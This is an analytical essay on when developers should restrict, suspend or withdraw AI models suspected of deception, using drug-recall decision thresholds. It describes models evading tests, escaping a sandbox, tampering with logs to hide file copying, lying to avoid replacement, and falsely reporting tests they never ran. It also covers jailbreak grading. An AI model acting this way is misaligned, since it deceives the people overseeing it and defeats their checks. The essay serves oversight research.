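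If the starting probability were 1%, the restriction would make sense before anyone found anything, and evidence of about 9 to 1 would justify withdrawal. Drug regulators can base a starting probability on thousands of past signals. AI developers have only a few past cases, so theirs is mostly a guess. They could still publish the guess so that outsiders could challenge it.

### Restrictions that a model can defeat

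A restriction may work less well when the hazard is real. If separate software cuts off a model's internet access, the restriction hardly depends on the model's honesty. But an instruction to tell the truth works only if the model follows it, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning is accurate. The next table keeps the loss from the restriction at 20% of the benefit and varies how much harm the restriction prevents.

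| Harm prevented | Restrict above | Pull above | Evidence needed to pull, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 8% | 87 to 1 |
| 45% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 15 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 12 to 1 |
| 20% or less | Never | 1% | 10 to 1 |

If the developer thinks the restriction is equally likely to work as planned or fail completely, it should use the 45% row. The threshold for pulling the model then falls from 8% to 1.5%, even though the evidence about the model has not changed.

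Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. A developer that suspects a model of deception should therefore rely on platform controls as far as possible.

### When the worst case dominates

The rule uses the average value of *H*, and a small chance of catastrophe can account for most of that average. Suppose experts think a real hazard would probably do harm of 1,000, but has a 1% chance of doing 100,000. The average is 1,990, and without a restriction the threshold for pulling the model is 0.5%. If they put that chance at 10%, the average is 10,900 and the threshold is 0.09%. This is below the starting probability of 0.1%, so under this rule the developer should have pulled the model before it deceived anyone.

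Nobody can currently measure whether such a chance is 1% or 10%. The rule is therefore least precise when the stakes are highest.

It still gives some guidance. If the average harm is 10,900 and a restriction prevents 90% of it, the restriction is worthwhile from the day of release, and evidence of about 7 to 1 is enough to pull the model. A developer that takes catastrophe seriously should therefore start with strong restrictions and withdraw the model on fairly modest evidence. Even weaker evidence would be enough if the restriction might fail in a catastrophe, which is likely if the developer designed it for ordinary misconduct.

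### Suspending a model to investigate

Suspension can lead to much smaller losses than withdrawal or a permanent restriction if an investigation can settle the question quickly. One example uses the original numbers, with *p* at 5% and an investigation that would reveal within two weeks whether the hazard is real.

| Action | Expected loss over the year |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 10 |
| Restrict it for the whole year | 7 |
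| Investigate while it stays in use, then withdraw it if the hazard is real | 2.4 |
| Suspend it, investigate, then withdraw it if the hazard is real | 0.9 |

By suspending the model, the developer loses about 0.4 in benefit and has a 5% chance of losing the rest of the year's benefit. If *p* were below 1%, it would be better to keep the model in use during the investigation, because the expected harm over those two weeks would be smaller than the benefit.

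These figures depend on the investigation giving a clear answer. If the model might recognize when it is being tested, two weeks of investigation may change *p* very little. The developer then faces the same choice and has lost two weeks of benefit.

### How models differ from drugs

A drug may damage the liver in only a few people whose bodies process it unusually, but all copies of a model share its faults, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect the others too. This raises *H*, because the same fault could appear at thousands of companies on the same day. It also makes a single case more informative, since the developer can replay it on another copy.

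A model may also detect that it is being tested and avoid the dangerous behavior. Passing the test then hardly lowers *p*, so a developer cannot clear a suspected model as easily as a regulator can clear a drug.

Repairs are uncertain for a similar reason. Suppose a developer confirms a lasting hazard and retrains the model. The developer believes there is a 70% chance that retraining removed the hazard, a 20% chance that it taught the model to conceal the hazard, and a 10% chance that it did nothing. New tests find no deception, which rules out only the possibility that retraining did nothing. The chance that the hazard remains is now 20 / 90, or 22%, far above the 8% threshold for pulling the model. A drug company that removes a contaminant doesn't have this problem, because contaminants can't learn to evade tests.

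Retraining a model also makes it a new product. A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same while the drug is on sale, so evidence about it can accumulate for decades. A record of 300,000 clean tasks is weaker evidence about a model after its developer has changed it. Developers also replace models quickly. Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*, an opinion article, points out that Anthropic shipped two major releases within ten weeks. A study that followed users for a year, as researchers do with drugs, could end long after the developer had replaced the model.

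Rival products reduce *B* because customers can switch to them, but they can also reduce the benefit of pulling a model. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested how much it would cost an attacker to get past the safeguards of four leading models. Its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If a government pulled Fable 5 to prevent misuse, attackers could turn to a model that is easier to misuse.

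The rule should therefore count only the harm that pulling the model would prevent. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway through other models, *H* falls from 1,000 to 200, and the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. Companies could respond by acting together. *Coordinated Pausing* examines how developers could all pause if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Finally, many of the people a model can harm never agreed to use it. A patient who takes natalizumab accepts a risk of brain infection in return for fewer relapses, but Hugging Face got nothing from the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Drugs occasionally harm outsiders too, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. With AI agents, though, this may be the main danger, so customers' willingness to accept a model's risks is weak evidence about *H*. A government might also give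 harm to outsiders extra weight. If it counted such harm double, and all the harm fell on outsiders, the threshold would halve.

### The case for acting on weaker evidence

A developer that hosts its model can often restore the previous version within a day, and reverse that decision just as quickly. If the old version provides nearly all the same benefits, so that *B* is 0.5 instead of 10, the threshold for pulling the new version falls to 0.05%. The developer can also use its logs to find out within days whether the first report was typical, which strengthens the case for rolling back. A drug regulator may need years to find that out, and patients may have nothing else to take. On this view, developers should roll back first and investigate afterward, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

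The argument is strong for a recent update but weakens as people come to depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment Corrections* that neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it, and they warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths.

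The previous version may also be worse. Anthropic's newer models gave far fewer dishonest summaries of their coding work than some older ones, so rolling back a model because of one deception could increase deception overall. A threshold of 0.05% would also produce many false alarms. If a developer acted on findings that just reached it, only 1 rollback in 2,000 would involve a real hazard. Customers would struggle to build products on a model that was withdrawn so often.

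Good logs also make it harder to justify a long suspension. If a developer can collect better evidence in two weeks, it should not need to keep a model offline for six months because of one report.

None of this applies once other people have the weights. Fast Company points out that even hosting a model does not fully prevent copying. It cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese AI companies used 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on its answers. Withdrawing Claude would not remove those models from use.

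### Graded responses

O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published one of the first detailed plans for responding to a dangerous model after release. They wrote it in 2023, well before the government or a developer suspended a leading model over its hacking abilities. They proposed five kinds of "deployment correction". The last column of the table covers how well each would work against deception.

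| Correction | Example | Likely effect on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people who misuse the model, or admit only approved customers | Small, unless the remaining users check the model's work |
| Limit how often people can use it | Cap the number of requests per hour | Fewer deceptions in total, but the same share of answers |
| Limit what it can do | Filter its answers or reduce its autonomy | Potentially large, if the model cannot get around the limit |
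| Limit what people use it for | Ban high-stakes uses | Less harm from each deception |
| Shut it down | Remove it from the market or destroy it | Ends the harm from a served model, but destroying it also destroys evidence |

The first correction suits misuse better than deception, because blocking a dishonest user does not make a dishonest model honest.

O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to choose their thresholds in advance and to agree on backups with customers whose safety depends on the model. In one example, a company discovers that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and gives everyone else an older model until it fixes the problem.

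O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses where people would be too slow, such as blocking instructions for a pathogen before they reach the user. Staff also need the power to act on problems that nobody foresaw, even if no threshold has been crossed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people could hold this power, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

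The plan offers a wide choice of responses but does not say how much evidence each one requires. The decision rule can fill part of that gap. In another example, attackers find ways past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but removes the model completely because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Under the rule, restricting access would have prevented too little of the harm, so the threshold for pulling the model fell.

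### The jailbreak severity scale

The Fable 5 suspension led the industry to draft a common way of grading jailbreaks. Anthropic announced four criteria on June 30, 2026, and was working on them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In early July, Anthropic published a first draft of the full Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

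| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers much more than existing tools do, enough to help even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines the level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, such as when nobody can repair the jailbreak soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

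Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would also score at or near zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. If they used the same technique, the jailbreak would score higher for discoverability, but a zero for capability gain would still end the scoring. Anthropic thus helped write a scale that supports its side of the dispute. The capability-gain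 criterion is still reasonable for judging one model at a time.

However, if five companies all sold models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them would score zero on the scale, even though pulling all five might prevent a great deal of harm. The scale also does not measure what users would lose if a company pulled the model. The June announcement set no level at which a company should withdraw a model. It was specific only about the most severe jailbreaks, for which Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately.

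In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, proposed another version, a rating that resembles CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026).

A scale's reliability depends on who does the scoring. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and describes its experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale might narrow the disputes about severity, but the developer can still choose a low number unless somebody independent does the scoring.

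None of these criteria fits deception well, because they measure what a model gives an attacker. A scale for deception could grade how much harm a successful deception would do, how many kinds of tasks it appears in, how ordinary the situations that trigger it are, and how likely people are to notice it. The second and third would help estimate *p*, and all four would help estimate *H*.

### Triggers fixed in advance

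Companies already set some thresholds before they know the test results. Their safety frameworks name capability levels that lead to closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's "High" level for hacking ability, so OpenAI added safeguards and a program for trusted users. GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 and would also have met OpenAI's definition of "High". But Anthropic had no threshold for hacking, so no formal procedure followed.

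Yet Anthropic was the more cautious of the two. It decided against a public release and offered the model only to approved partners for defensive work. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) reports that the model had broken out of its test environment during internal testing. A company can therefore act cautiously without a trigger, but a trigger lets outsiders know what the company should do and tell if it fails to do it.

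Promises to withdraw a model tend to be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for promising to pause development "when necessary" and to remove a model from the market "as a last resort" without specifying what would trigger either step. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives an example that specifies the trigger, the action and the person responsible. If a model's average toxicity score exceeds a set limit, software restores the last version that passed its tests. The developer then repeats the tests, and the head of safety has to approve the repair.

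Toxicity is easier to score automatically than deception. Triggers for deception might look like this:

1. If confirmed deceptions exceed a set rate, the developer restricts the model within a day.
2. If the model makes one confirmed attempt to disable or mislead its monitoring, the developer suspends it and tells the regulator.
3. If the developer cannot show within 30 days that *p* is below the threshold for pulling the model, the suspension becomes a withdrawal.

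The third trigger puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as American law does when a drug is no longer shown to be safe. The first trigger could backfire, because a developer that wanted to stay below the limit could look for deception less carefully or confirm fewer cases. An outside reviewer would therefore have to check the monitoring as well as the count.

### Whether a developer would act

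Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer might keep using a model even after it is caught trying to escape. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* repeats this point.

The decision rule suggests one reason for this doubt. Suppose pulling a model would cost society 10 but would cost its developer 30, because customers would move to rivals. Suppose also that the developer would bear only 100 of the 1,000 in harm. The best threshold would then be 1% for society but 30% for the developer. O'Brien and colleagues similarly warn that a company that pulls a model for safety reasons may fall behind companies that care less about safety.

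OpenAI's recent decisions are some evidence against the doubt. It paused an internal model and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over misconduct. But neither model had outside customers, so stopping them cost less than withdrawing a product already on sale. OpenAI did not treat GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent unauthorized attacks in a test as a reason to withdraw that model. No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a widely used model because it was caught scheming. A trigger backed by penalties would help by giving the developer a stronger reason to act.

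### Three invented findings

Suppose first that a coding assistant lies in 1 of every 200 tasks by reporting a test it never ran. The developer can confirm this from the logs, so *p* is close to 100%, and the decision depends on *H* and *B*. The assistant does a million tasks a week, so it tells 5,000 lies. Each costs the user an average of $40 in extra work, for a weekly harm of $200,000. The assistant saves its users $500,000 a week compared with the next best product, so the developer should not pull it.

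It should still fix the problem. A separate program could compare each report with the log and catch 90% of the lies. If the program reduced the assistant's benefit by $25,000 a week, the total loss would fall from $200,000 to $45,000.

If 1 lie in 1,000 also led to a $100,000 failure, the weekly harm would be $700,000, and pulling the assistant would be better than doing nothing. The checking program would still be the best choice, because it would reduce the loss to $95,000. Pulling the assistant would make sense only if no such check worked.

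Cheating on ordinary work is common enough that a rule to withdraw any model that cheats would remove some leading models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios.

The second finding is a single, well-documented attempt to deceive the developer. During ordinary internal work, a model copies a confidential file and then edits a log to hide the copying. The original values of *B* and *H* apply, and the starting probability is 0.1%. Suppose the developer expects to catch something like this in 20% of models with a lasting hazard and in 0.2% of models without one. The finding is then 100 times as likely if the model has a lasting hazard, which raises *p* to about 9%, just above the 8% threshold for pulling the model.

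The threshold should also fall, because the model tampered with a log and the restriction may depend on such logs. If the developer now expects the restriction to prevent only 45% of the harm, it should pull the model once *p* is above 1.5%.

Replays could change *p* a lot, so the developer should suspend the model and run them. Suppose the behavior disappears when the developer clarifies a conflicting instruction, and this result is five times as likely if there is no lasting hazard. Then *p* falls to about 2%. The model could return under a restriction that it cannot tamper with, but not under the one that depends on its logs. If the model instead falsifies records in several unrelated tasks, and this is ten times as likely with a lasting hazard, *p* rises to about 50% and the developer should withdraw the model.

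In the third case, a model deceives people only in contrived tests. Testers tell it that a rival will replace it in an hour and leave it an easy way to prevent this, and the model lies to its supervisors. Suppose 60% of models with a lasting hazard would lie in this test, but so would 30% of models without one, because the scenario strongly encourages lying. The lie is then only twice as likely from a model with the hazard, so *p* rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, just short of the threshold for a restriction.

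The developer should then leave the model in use, search its logs for similar situations and build a more realistic test. If a real hazard would do ten times as much harm as assumed, both thresholds would be ten times lower, and the developer should restrict the model immediately but still not pull it.

Suppose the testers then remove the dramatic story and the model still lies. If that result is ten times as likely with a lasting hazard as without one, *p* rises to about 2%. With the original value of *H*, a probability that high justifies the restriction that prevents 90% of the harm. If the only available restriction would prevent 45%, the developer should pull the model, even though it has never deceived anyone outside a test.
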